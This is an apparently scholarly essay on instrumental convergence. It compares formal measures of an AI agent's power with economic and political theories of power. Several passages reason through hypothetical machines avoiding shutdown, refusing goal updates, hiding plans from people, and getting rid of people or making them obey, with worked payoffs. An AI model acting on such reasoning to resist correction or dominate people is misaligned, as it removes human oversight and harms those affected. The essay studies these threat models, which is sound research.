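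Kreps starts with menus, while Turner and colleagues derive an agent's options from the states it can reach and the actions that take it there. This is useful because we can describe a maze without listing every route through it, but it is a fairly small addition. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, a 2014 economics paper, had already extended Kreps's approach to problems such as saving, where what people consume today affects tomorrow's menu. It uses Bellman equations, which define the value of a situation through the situations it can lead to and are also a standard way to calculate V\*. In that paper, people remain uncertain about their future tastes, so they always have some reason to stay flexible, whereas a machine with a fixed reward function can give up all its other options once it has reached the best state.

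Sher treated options as probabilities of outcomes before Tarsney did. He compares owning a bicycle with sharing one that someone else is using a third of the time. For any destination, the owner can choose to go there, while the sharer can choose only a two-thirds chance of going and a one-third chance of staying at home. Tarsney is more original in asking how often random agents would prefer one such set of options to another.

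The use of permutations is a more substantial addition. Kreps and Arrow need probabilities for different tastes, and it is hard to see where we would get these for the goals of future machines. Foster describes an alternative that doesn't need probabilities. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, for every taste the person might have, its best item is at least as good as the other's best item. His example is Kamala, who sometimes wants films with many dances and few fights, and sometimes the opposite. Her ranking of four films reverses with her mood, but in either mood a choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting suits her better than a choice between the two films in the middle.

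This method works well when we can rule out some tastes. But if every taste is possible, it can rank one menu above another only when the first contains everything in the second, so it can't compare one room on the left with two different rooms on the right. Turner and colleagues make that comparison by reshuffling rewards, and they still don't need to know how likely each goal is.

Earlier work on ranking menus of options already used this symmetry. Foster restates Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom as the requirement that permuting the options leaves a menu's rank unchanged. Turner and colleagues permute goals instead, and compare this to a vote in which every reshuffling of a goal counts equally. They acknowledge that some reshufflings may be more likely than others in practice. Their approach lets them prove results without probabilities, but making predictions requires them.

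Treating shutdown as a loss of options adds little mathematically, since shutdown is a menu with one item, but it is more interesting as an application. Economic models of flexibility normally assume that the person who chooses a menu will be there later to choose from it. Turner and colleagues include the agent's own survival among the things its actions can affect. The reasoning that explains why a diner prefers a longer menu can then also explain why a machine might avoid shutdown.

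The theorem about larger sets gives different results depending on how we count the states. Suppose switching off a robot freezes its arm in one of 100 positions, and the modeller counts each as a separate shutdown state but gives the running robot only three lasting states. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, a patient robot would stay on only long enough to move its arm to the position with the highest reward before shutting down. A running robot can hold its arm in 100 positions too, but we would have to decide whether to count those as separate states before applying the theorem.

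Tarsney's argument about survival doesn't depend on how we count. If a patient robot can always be switched off later in its present position, it can do at least as well by staying on for now as by being switched off immediately. This follows from Kreps's principle that a menu is at least as good as any part of it.

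## Ranking bundles of means when ends differ

Kreps's diner never does worse with a longer menu if it includes everything on the shorter one. But people often have to choose between bundles where neither includes everything in the other, such as a job with more money and a job with more authority. Two people who want more of both can still disagree about which job is better, because they want the money and the authority for different things. This disagreement makes it hard to add up general-purpose means, whether to compare citizens' shares or to predict what an agent will choose.

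### Rawls's index problem

Rawls's parties can easily choose between two sets of principles if one would give them at least as much of every primary good and more of some. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2022) asks in *The Indexing Problem* what they should do if one set would give them more income but less power. They need an index that turns a list of goods into a single number, and to build it they must know how much income a given amount of power is worth.

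Suppose Grace and Hamid work in a factory run by a committee. Grace would give up £2,000 a year for an extra vote on the committee, and Hamid would give up £10,000. If they can choose between £45,000 with two votes and £40,000 with three, Grace will take the extra money and Hamid will take the extra vote. An index that counts each vote as £3,000 ranks the options as Grace does, and one that counts each vote as £7,000 ranks them as Hamid does, but no single index can match both rankings.

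Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, argued that weighing several primary goods is "in principle as difficult" as comparing people's satisfaction, which primary goods were supposed to make unnecessary. The problem disappears if income is the only good on the list. But then a man content with water and soy flour counts as being as well off as one desperate for old claret and plovers' eggs, as long as they have the same income.

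A more serious example, much like Sen's wheelchair user, is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year. Arrow says Rawls could recognize this need by adding health to the list of primary goods, but someone would then have to weigh health against wealth. In general, each good we add to make the comparison fairer means choosing another weight.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, found that the difference principle can conflict with the Pareto principle even when people's shares are measured by income alone. The Pareto principle tells a society to prefer one arrangement to another if everyone in it does. Suppose the factory could pay everyone £41,000 with one vote each or £40,000 with four. Grace and Hamid both prefer the second, and all their colleagues might too. But the difference principle favours the first, because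 it gives the worst-off more income.

Blair (1988), in *The Primary-Goods Indexation Problem in Rawls's Theory of Justice*, concluded that Rawls's argument is consistent with only very simple and unattractive ways of combining several goods, in which some goods matter vastly more than others. An extreme example would be an index that compares incomes first and uses votes only to break ties, so that an extra £1 would outweigh any number of votes.

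### Rawls's replies

Rawls accepts an ordering like this between liberty and income. The basic liberties take priority over the other goods, and fair equality of opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. So nobody has to decide how much income would make up for losing freedom of speech. In *A Theory of Justice*, he supported the priority of liberty by supposing that people would not trade liberty for economic gain once they reached a certain level of wealth. Arrow calls this an empirical judgement and leaves readers to decide how far to rely on it. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls bases the priority instead on citizens' interests in developing and exercising their two moral powers.

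These priorities still leave three kinds of goods to weigh: the authority of offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls mostly avoids the problem in that essay by applying the difference principle to income and wealth alone, which he calls its simplest form. He admits that this presumably can't settle whether a democracy should have private ownership or socialism, because the answer also depends on the goods he left out. Schwartz's socialist would have cared about that choice. Rawls adds that the parties need to fix only the general form of the index and some limits on the weights, and that people can fill in the details once they know more about their society.

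Rawls's more important reply is that the index doesn't have to match anyone's preferences. A doctor decides which patient to treat first by medical need, even if another patient would be more pleased to be seen. Similarly, Rawls thinks wanting something strongly doesn't give anyone a claim on society's resources. Hamid may look for a job with more authority, but minding strongly that he has too few votes doesn't entitle him to extra income. The Pareto principle is also subordinate in Rawls's theory, so he doesn't regard Gibbard's result as a serious problem.

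This is a good answer to the complaint that the index ignores people's tastes, but it doesn't supply the missing weights. Citizens' interest in forming and revising a view of how to live is a plausible reason for putting freedom of thought before income. It is much harder to see how we could use that interest to decide whether a vote on a factory committee is worth £3,000 or £7,000.

### More of everything

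Sen and others have argued that some comparisons are easy even without an index, since a person who has more of every good than another is surely better off. *Liberal Resourcism* argues that even this principle leads to incoherence if we also let each person's own view of the good life settle which of her possible situations is better for her.

We can see why by giving Grace and Hamid two possible jobs each, with the same values for votes as before:

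| Person | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | £40,000 and 4 votes | £46,000 and 1 vote |
| Hamid | £38,000 and 3 votes | £48,000 and 2 votes |

In their first jobs, Grace has more money and more votes than Hamid, so she is better off. If she moved to her second job, she would lose three votes, worth £2,000 each to her, and earn £6,000 more, so she would be as well off as before. If Hamid moved to his second job, he would lose one vote, worth £10,000 to him, and earn £10,000 more, so he would also be as well off as before. Grace would therefore still be better off than Hamid. But in their second jobs Hamid would have more money and more votes than Grace, so he must be better off than her.

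We have to give up either the idea that a person who has more of everything than someone else is better off, or the idea that people's own preferences determine how well off they are in each job. *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2007) finds a similar tension in comparisons of living standards, even with only minimal respect for people's different values. Rawls avoids the contradiction by using one index for everyone.

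The theorems about optimal agents avoid it too, because each agent compares only its own options, not how well off it is relative to another agent. If it can have more money and more votes without giving anything up, it can take both. Mixtures are still a problem for these theorems because agents with different goals will choose differently between them.

### Power has no common unit

Economists can usually compare mixtures of goods because the goods have prices. Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 resources and no money, in which every resource would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of each of the others. People avoid this by choosing one resource, such as gold or rice, and stating all prices in terms of it. He thinks goods need a common measure of value before anything can work well as a medium of exchange. The lack of such a measure for power is therefore a serious flaw in the comparison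 with money.

Baldwin reports that Parsons first describes power, like money, as both a medium of exchange and a measure of value. A few pages later, Parsons says the two differ crucially because money can be measured along a single line and power can't, which he attributes to the hierarchical nature of power. Karl Deutsch suggested estimating power from the resources behind it, such as the number of supporters, voters or soldiers someone has.

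Baldwin replies that soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs and dollars, but that it is hard to decide how many votes are worth one soldier. Traders had the same problem with pigs and sacks of grain before they had money. He therefore rejects Parsons's explanation and says that power is hard to measure because people have never agreed on a standard unit for it. He suggests that prehistoric people may have found political power easier to measure than purchasing power, if they agreed that political power depended on physical strength.

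Even an agreed exchange rate is useful only if people can exchange things at that rate. Suppose everyone agreed to count a soldier as equal to 1,000 votes. A general with 100 soldiers still couldn't exchange them for 100,000 votes at the next election, so the agreed rate would be little help in judging what he could do.

Baldwin recognizes that political power is harder than money to transfer from one use to another. A police officer's authority covers only certain matters, and even a president's powers are limited in a constitutional democracy. Politics has no "general purpose" currency. Whether a judge or a health minister has more power depends on whether one wants a thief sent to prison or a hospital opened, since each can do only one of these.

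Power is more like money in a totalitarian state, where membership of the ruling party may help someone get their way at home, in shops and on the street. Baldwin doubts that we should want power to work this way, because he suspects that narrowly restricting what each official can do may help keep government limited, even if it makes politics less efficient.

### A veto or a boost

Tarsney proves that mixtures also limit what we can predict about agents whose goals we don't know. The four definitions of power in his positive results leave many pairs of options unranked. He shows in Proposition 5 that no other ranking can cover every pair with a random agent always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and strictly more likely if it is ranked strictly higher.

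His proof works for three or more outcomes, so we can use the example of the council that will build a library, a swimming pool or a park. A machine must choose between a veto and a boost. A veto lets it rule out one project, after which the council will choose each of the other two with probability 1/2. A boost lets it raise one project's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

A machine that values two of the projects at 1 and the third at 0 can use the veto to rule out the third, so the veto is worth 1 to it. The boost is worth only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, because the council may still build the third project. The boost is worth more than the veto to a machine that values only one project at 1 and the other two at 0, because the boost gives that project a probability of 3/5 and the veto gives it 1/2.

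| Machine | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Each option treats all three projects alike, so relabelling the projects doesn't help us compare the two options. Only the veto can reduce a project's probability to zero, and only the boost can raise one above 1/2.

Having no idea which projects a machine will like leaves open whether most machines are easily pleased or hard to please. If they are all easily pleased, and equally likely to dislike any of the three projects, they will all choose the veto. If they are all hard to please, and equally likely to favour any of the three, they will all choose the boost. Both assumptions treat the projects symmetrically. Tarsney also requires every range of possible utilities to have some probability, but distributions that meet this requirement can come as close as we like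 to these two, so that nearly all random agents choose the veto under one and the boost under the other. A complete ranking has to put one option at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong about one of these distributions.

Tarsney considers a seemingly natural measure of power. For every possible set of outcomes, we find the highest probability with which the agent can bring about one of them, and then average these probabilities across the sets. In the council example, which has eight sets including the empty one, the veto scores about 0.69 and the boost 0.65. The veto therefore gives more power on this measure, but every hard-to-please machine will still choose the boost.

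How an agent's values are distributed across outcomes can also affect what kind of power it needs. Tarsney points out that an agent that finds most outcomes about equally good will want influence over the few that are unusually good or bad. An agent that sorts outcomes into a good half and a bad half will mainly want to secure an outcome from the good half, and won't care much which one. Neither agent's idea of power has to be more sensible than the other's.

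### Absolute power

The disagreement disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can also choose at random between outcomes, so it can produce any set of probabilities that a lesser power could. So no goal is better served by having less power. Similarly, Grace and Hamid could both accept a job that pays at least as much and carries at least as many votes as every other job, without needing an index.

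Absolute power over the council is worth 1 to both kinds of machine, and they may take large risks to get it. Suppose a machine has the boost and can try for absolute power, but will get an outcome worth 0 if it fails. An easily pleased machine will try if the risk of failure is below 1/5, and a hard-to-please machine will try if it is below 2/5. An easily pleased machine that has the veto won't take any risk, because the veto already guarantees it a project it likes.

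No agent is likely to have absolute power, and perhaps none could. But Tarsney notes that small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose a machine could give any project a probability of 95 per cent, with the rest divided equally between the other two. This power would be worth 0.95 to a hard-to-please machine and 0.975 to an easily pleased one. Both would prefer it to the boost, though the easily pleased machine would slightly prefer the veto, which is worth 1 to it.

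Tarsney argues that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of controlling nearly everything. It is much less useful if even the most powerful agents must choose between limited kinds of influence, as the most powerful people do now. Seeking power can also rule out things that some agents want, such as a quiet private life.

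### Ways to settle the ranking

Rawls settles how to compare citizens' shares with a normative ruling. This is legitimate in a theory of justice, because the parties are choosing the standard by which citizens will judge one another's claims. But the ruling doesn't help predict choices. Even if the parties agreed that a vote was worth £5,000, Grace would still pay only £2,000 for one, and what a machine would pay would depend on its own goal.

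A market price can change what people choose by turning a choice between mixtures into a choice between a larger and a smaller budget. Suppose Grace and Hamid's factory let people buy and sell votes at £5,000 each. Grace's first job, with £40,000 and four votes, would then be worth £60,000, and her second, with £46,000 and one vote, would be worth £51,000. She was indifferent between them when she had to keep her votes, but now she would prefer the first, because she could sell its votes and buy everything the second job would have let her buy, with £9,000 left over. Hamid would prefer the first too, although he would use the money to buy more votes.

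Ranking bundles by price works only for things that people can trade, and only if each person trades too little to affect the price. Rawls's principles would not let people buy public offices, because offices must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Coleman's model gives something like prices to political resources, but it assumes that actors can exchange control over them. Some of Bostrom's convergent means would also be hard to price, such as survival, because an agent that gave it up could not use what it received in return.

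Where there is no market, we can ask what people would be willing to pay. *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (Fleurbaey 2008) describes how to use the answers to adjust a person's income for other things that affect her well-being. We choose a reference level for each of these things and work out what income would leave her as well off at that level as she is now. This respects her own preferences, but the choice of reference level can determine who counts as better off. If the reference level is one vote, Grace's second job is equivalent to £46,000 and Hamid's to £58,000. If it is four votes, Grace's is equivalent to £40,000 and Hamid's to £28,000. Someone therefore has to choose a reference level before we can use the method to compare them.

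A natural way to predict what machines will choose is to assume a distribution of goals. Suppose a machine values its favourite project at 1, its least favourite at 0 and the remaining one at m. The veto is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost is worth 3/5 + m/5, so the machine will choose the veto if m is above 1/3. If we draw each project's value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescale the values so that the best is 1 and the worst 0, m is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Two thirds of machines will therefore choose the veto. If m is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, only one third will.

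A distribution gives a definite prediction, but a different distribution can reverse it. POWER has the same limitation. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research and says the challenge is to justify the distribution.

We could also accept that some bundles have no common ranking. Gibbard replaced Rawls's index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, and Tarsney's definitions of power are partial orderings too. Leaving some bundles unranked is a bigger drawback for Gibbard's purpose than for Tarsney's. A government choosing between two tax systems has to pick one even if the ordering doesn't rank them, whereas someone trying to predict a machine's choice can admit that they don't know.

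## When other agents hold the means

The machine's power to veto or boost the council's projects depended on the council always going along with it. A real council could change its mind, ask for something in return or take the influence away. Other people have this kind of control over many general-purpose means, either because they own them or because the means consist of what those people are willing to do. The theorems about optimal agents are of little help with such means, because they model a single agent and treat everyone else as part of its environment.

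### One agent and its surroundings

Suppose a machine is trying to acquire the computers in a warehouse. It could steal them, buy them, or persuade the city to requisition them. In a Markov decision process, each of these is an action. If all three are certain to work, take equally long and leave the machine able to reach equivalent futures, they give it the same POWER. But a burglary makes the owner poorer, a sale gives her money she preferred to the computers, and a requisition binds her only as long as people accept the city's authority.

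A modeller can include some of these differences, for example by giving the burglary a 20 per cent chance of ending with the police switching the machine off. But the modeller then has to decide beforehand how people will react, and treat their reactions as fixed, even though people act on what they expect the machine to do. A warehouse owner who expects a burglary, for instance, buys a better lock. The formula for POWER also leaves out what the owner can do afterwards, because it measures only the machine's prospects.

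Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about has the same gap. It gives a machine a reason to obtain what people own, but we can't infer from it whether the machine will rob them or trade with them. Suppose the people in that region run a power station, and the machine offers them medical advice that takes 1 unit of energy to produce, in exchange for 100 units. If they accept, the machine has extracted a net 99 units from the region, and the people may be delighted. Seizing the power station could satisfy the theorem too.

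### When one agent's power is another's loss

Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power in the sense of having options isn't a fixed stock that people have to divide.

The friends all have this power, but if one insisted on anchovies and another insisted on none, at least one of them would fail. Tarsney suggests that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. One friend can then guarantee anchovies only if nobody else can prevent them. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself will also have reason to disempower others.

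Hobbes writes about people in this position in the *Elements of Law*, where he remarks that equal powers destroy each other when opposed. If two men pull a cart in opposite directions with forces of 10 and 7, it moves as if one man were pulling with a force of 3. If their aims change and they pull in the same direction, each as hard as before, the combined force is 17.

Read argues that Hobbes deliberately defined power in neutral terms, so that readers would be shocked by what happens when people seek good things amid scarcity, with little trust and no enforceable law. In those conditions nobody is safe, and striking first is best. But a government makes it easier for people to live in peace and less dangerous for them to trust one another. Whether one person's power must still come at another's expense is then a separate question.

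Whether one person's gain requires another's loss depends partly on what people want. Hobbes's "glory" is pleasure in having more power than a rival, so one person's glory requires another's defeat. But two singers can each believe they are the better one, and both will be content as long as nothing forces them to settle the matter.

War makes power rivalrous whatever the two sides originally wanted. Both may wish to avoid ruin, but while they are fighting, anything that helps one harms the other. Some theorists of international relations apply this to peacetime as well. Robert Gilpin, for example, argued that two states can both grow richer, but that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. That is true if power means the chance of winning a war between them, because if one state's chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the other's must fall. It doesn't follow for everything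 else that states want from each other. As Baldwin pointed out, A and B can each become more able to get the other to do something. This happens when two neighbours start minding each other's children, and Emerson would say their mutual dependence has grown.

If a machine that only wants to calculate pi expects to fight for its computers, its chance of keeping them depends on how strong it is compared with its opponents. This gives it a reason to weaken its opponents, even though it has no interest in glory and even if they own nothing it wants. The expectation of conflict may therefore do more than the machine's goal to make power rivalrous.

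### POWER for several agents

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working with Alex Turner as his mentor, extended a simplified version of POWER to games with several players. Each player has a goal drawn at random, which game theorists call a type, and chooses an action without seeing what the others choose. A player's POWER is the best result that the player could expect against the strategies the others are actually using, averaged over the goals the player might have:

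POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, and f is the reward that player i can expect from action a when i's goal is t. The maximum is over i's actions and the average is over i's goals. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, because POWER measures what the player could do.

Stavrianos proves a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because a player's POWER is what the player could get, which is never less than what the player does get. Total POWER equals total reward only if every player is already doing as well as possible.

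Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, so that c is 1. Nia always plays rock and Omar always plays scissors.

| Strategies | Nia's POWER | Omar's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nia plays rock, Omar plays scissors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nia plays rock, Omar chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

At first Nia and Omar could each win every time by choosing the right reply, although Omar always loses. When he starts choosing at random, his results improve but his POWER doesn't, because he could already have beaten Nia by playing paper. Nia's POWER falls, since she can no longer exploit his mistake. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

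This explains how power can look plentiful among people who don't use it, like the friends ordering pizza, and become scarce once they do. But it assumes that the players' goals are exactly opposed, the condition most favourable to rivalry. A baker and a machine that calculates pi are not playing a constant-sum game, because both would gain from a cheaper way to generate electricity and lose if the power station burned down.

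At the other extreme, the players all want the same thing. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much POWER as they would if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café, and both value meeting at the good café at 2, meeting at the bad one at 1 and missing each other at 0. If each expects the other to be at the bad café, neither can get more than 1. Besides a shared goal, they need a way to coordinate. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a general relationship between how far players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is. This relationship is a hypothesis, and only the constant-sum case has a full proof.

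#### A human and a machine on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) studied the cases in between by computing POWER in small simulated worlds. In one, two agents move around a grid of nine squares. One stands for a human and the other for an AI system. They can share a square or pass through each other, so neither can block the other. A reward function gives a number to each of the 81 ways of placing the two agents.

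The human learns first, finding the best policy for each reward function it might have while the machine moves at random. The machine then finds its own best policy while the human's stays fixed. This represents a machine that learns so much faster than people that their behavior barely changes while it learns. Harris and Suo then calculate each agent's POWER for every placement.

When the two agents always have the same reward function, they also have the same POWER everywhere. The human's POWER is 0.921 when it is in a corner and the machine is in the centre, where the most moves are available, and 0.914 when they change places. The machine is better at getting the reward they share, so the human gains more from the machine's freedom of movement than from its own.

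When the two reward functions are independent, the human has most POWER when it is in the centre and the machine is in a corner. Across the 81 placements, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so placements that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo also gave the agents identical rewards some of the time and independent rewards the rest. The correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation in rewards reached about 0.2. In this world, then, agents with unrelated goals still conflict over means. Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, but limits the claim to the settings the pair studied.

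The agents conflict even though they can't get in each other's way, because their rewards depend on where both of them are. If the human cared only about its own square, the machine's position would make no difference to it. The two agents' goals are statistically independent, but they are about the same thing, as when two people with unrelated tastes have to furnish one room. People and machines would often be in that situation if machines had goals about the whole world, and less often if most goals were local.

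The machine's POWER in this experiment also hardly depends on where the human is, because the machine can exploit the human's frozen policy from almost anywhere. The machine therefore has almost no reason to confine the human, even though the human has a reason to want the machine confined to a corner. The human loses power as a side effect of the machine's freedom, not because the machine disempowers people in order to gain power. The human also can't adapt, bargain or defend itself, so the experiment gives little evidence about agents of similar ability.

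#### Making other people's power the goal

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) starts from the same worry about power-seeking machines, but explores what would happen if an AI system aimed to increase people's power. It defines a measure of people's long-term power, which the system would increase "softly". This roughly means favouring actions that score well without always choosing the one that scores highest. The paper cautiously concludes that this might be a safer goal than pursuing people's welfare directly.

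Read gives a reason the two goals differ. A slaveholder may feed his slaves well, but benefits that come entirely from someone else's actions don't show that the recipients have much power. A machine that gave people everything they wanted could similarly leave them unable to do anything without it.

A goal of this kind requires a way of adding up different people's power, which is hard where one person's power comes at another's expense. Read warns that a large increase in total power may go to very few people. His example comes from the sociologist Michael Mann, who used Parsons's idea of power creation to describe the first states, around 3000 BC. Mann thought those states could do far more than earlier societies, but that most of the people in them were trapped and worse off.

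### From more options to fewer people in charge

The best argument for Turner and colleagues' conjecture, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, is that any region an agent can reach contains limited matter and energy. If more of them would always help, the agent will eventually use up everything unowned, and the rest will belong to others. Trade can make existing resources more valuable, but it can't increase the total supply of matter and energy.

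This argument implies that rivalry is likely eventually among agents that can always use more resources to pursue their goals. It is much less informative about when the rivalry will begin, since an agent with plenty of unclaimed energy nearby has no need to take anyone else's. It also considers other agents only as owners of resources, but according to Gallow's argument, as reported by Thorstad, they are also a source of options.

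Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose a very patient machine can reach 3 lasting futures by itself and 10 more that involve people, such as running a hospital or playing in a chess league. Suppose also that 4 of those 10 require people to be free, as a genuine election does. If people stay free, there is a 30 per cent chance that they will shut the machine down before it reaches any of these futures. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is as follows:

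| What the machine does | Futures it can choose from | Chance of shutdown | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets rid of people | 3 | None | 0.75 |
| Leaves people free | 13 | 30 per cent | 0.80 |
| Keeps people but makes them obey | 9 | None | 0.90 |

Gallow's point counts here against getting rid of people, because the machine has more POWER if it leaves them free. That would change if the chance of shutdown rose above about 42 per cent. Getting rid of people is also irreversible, so the result that favours leaving a vase unbroken can also count against it.

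His point is much weaker against domination. A machine that makes people obey keeps most of the options they provide and removes the risk that they will shut it down. In this example, it would do better to leave them free only if that risk were below about 7 per cent. The friends ordering pizza show why obedience is attractive, since each has absolute power only because the others give way.

These figures are averages over many goals, but each machine acts on only one. With 13 equally promising futures, 3 machines in 13 will prefer one of the solitary futures to all the others. People can't offer these machines anything they want more, so any risk of being shut down gives them a reason to get rid of people, unless they would rather be shut down. The figures also depend on how many futures the modeller counts as involving people. Without a way to settle that number, we can't use the theorems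 to support either Turner and colleagues' conjecture or Gallow's reply in general.

### Would a very capable agent still need people?

The social theories address cooperation between agents, which single-agent models leave out. Emerson's account of dependence identifies who could refuse to cooperate and what each side would lose if they did. Parsons's account of legitimacy explains why people often comply without being bribed or watched. Both help predict a machine's behavior only if the machine needs something it can't easily get without people.

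The best case that a machine would still need people's cooperation after seizing their resources draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt. She held that power belongs to a group, never to an individual, and exists only while the group acts together. Read thinks she separates power from violence too sharply, but her examples support the more modest claim that even a ruler who governs by terror relies on secret police and informers, and can't terrorize all of them into working for him at the same time. Similarly, a machine that seized a hospital's building and equipment would still need the nurses to come to work.

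A machine that was better than people at everything could also gain from trading with them, as long as its time was limited, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose it can make 100 computers or repair 100 pumps in a day, while a town can make 1 computer or repair 20 pumps. To repair 20 pumps itself, the machine would have to give up making 20 computers. If it gives the town 10 computers to do the work instead, it ends up with 10 more than if it had done the repairs itself, and the town gets ten times as many computers as it could have made.

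The best counterargument is that people's cooperation is mostly a way of getting labour, materials and knowledge, which a capable enough machine could get in other ways. In Emerson's terms, dependence falls as the alternatives improve, however much an agent cares about what it needs. A machine with reliable robots would not need the nurses, and it would not need to terrorize copies of itself that shared its goal. Comparative advantage doesn't help people much here, because it shows that trade is better than isolation, not that it is better than conquest. If the town's land and electricity could support a second machine that made 100 computers a day, the first machine would gain far more by taking them than by trading, which saves it 10 computers a day.

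This second case seems stronger for a machine that already has its own factories, power stations and robots, unless its goals require people to act freely. But the machine would first have to acquire all of those things, probably while it still relied on people to build them, supply them and leave them switched on. During that period, people would have some power over the machine and a reason to keep it dependent on them. The machine would have a reason to hide its plans if it expected people to object.

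A machine might also need the cooperation of other machines with different goals. If several were about equally strong, each might accept rules that limited what it could take, because it would lose more by fighting. We can't assume those rules would also protect people. The losers of an election accept defeat because they may win next time, but as Read adds, this requires a real chance of winning, not just a formal right to compete. Machines of similar strength could offer one another that chance, but people who had become much weaker than all of them might be unable to make the machines offer it to them.

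## From counting goals to predicting agents

Whether a machine would still need people matters most if the machine is likely to seek power over them. The permutation argument alone can't show that it is. The argument implies that most reshufflings of a goal favour keeping options open, but not that a real machine is likely to have one of those goals. To predict a machine's behaviour from a count of goals, we also need either a probability for each goal or an account of how machines acquire their goals.

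### Goals drawn at random

Gallow uses about the simplest possible probability model of a machine's goals. He represents the goals by giving a number to every complete way the world might turn out, and draws each number independently. The distributions are all symmetric about the same average, so we have no reason to expect the machine to prefer any particular outcome. He then asks whether a rational machine with random goals would choose some options more often than others.

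In a single choice between two options, a machine with random goals is as likely to prefer stealing a warehouse full of computers as to prefer leaving them alone. This is because every set of goals it might have has an equally likely mirror image, in which everything above the average is equally far below it, and the other way round. Swapping one set for the other reverses the machine's preference. With three or more options the chances can differ, though in the decisions Gallow cares about most, each of three options always has at least a 25 per cent chance of being preferred.

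The theorems about optimal agents go further than this, partly because they concern choices that lead to more choices, and Gallow finds a bias in those too. They also describe outcomes in less detail than Gallow does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cares about the states that regions end up in, but not about how it produced them, so extra resources can only help it. Gallow's outcomes include what the machine did. A machine that wants to calculate pi might dislike interrupting its work to take people's computers, even if it could calculate faster afterwards. Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule this out in advance, since real choices do differ in such ways.

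Most of Gallow's random goals are very strange. Because he draws every number separately, a machine might rank a world with 1,000 paperclips near the top and an otherwise identical world with 1,001 near the bottom. People's goals are more orderly. Someone who wants a house will be pleased with nearly any future in which she owns it, whichever bank account the money came from, and this is a large part of why money is useful to her. So we can't infer from Gallow's result that machines with more orderly goals would have no use for resources. But it does show that complete ignorance about a machine's goals is not a good enough reason to expect it to seek resources, and that we have to assume something about what those goals are like.

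#### Three biases

Gallow finds three biases, one of which is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose a machine has three options. One leads to a single known outcome, and each of the others is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes. If the values of all nine outcomes come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the predictable option will be best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent. This is because the value of a single outcome is more often very high or very low than an average of four, which also makes the predictable option the most likely to be the worst.

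This bias has no obvious connection with Bostrom's list, and it may even count against cognitive enhancement, because a machine may be unable to predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. The bias also gives no clear reason to expect a machine to attack humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them might not be, because it would depend on how they fought back.

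Another bias favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a machine is offered one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the machine will pass up the first prize four times out of five. Gallow finds this bias in machines that settle on a plan and stick to it and in machines that predict their own later choices and work backwards from them.

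Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which destroys it one time in six. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The machine has only one way to stop now but many ways to continue, so, other things being equal, he expects a machine with random goals to play.

The roulette example is less convincing than the prize example. It works only if the machine treats surviving one round and surviving two rounds as separate outcomes, each with its own random value. If the machine cared only about whether it was still running at the end, half of all random machines would want to be running, and those machines would take the safe option immediately. The example shows that having more choices later is different from surviving, but it doesn't show that machines with ordinary goals would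 gamble with their existence.

Only the remaining bias matches an item on Bostrom's list. Suppose a gardening machine will soon plant either roses or tulips, and someone offers it an update that would make it prefer roses. It can keep its goals and plant roses, keep its goals and plant tulips, or accept the update and plant roses. If each of these futures is equally likely to be its favourite, it will refuse the update two times out of three. As with the prizes, the bias arises because the update takes away one of the machine's options.

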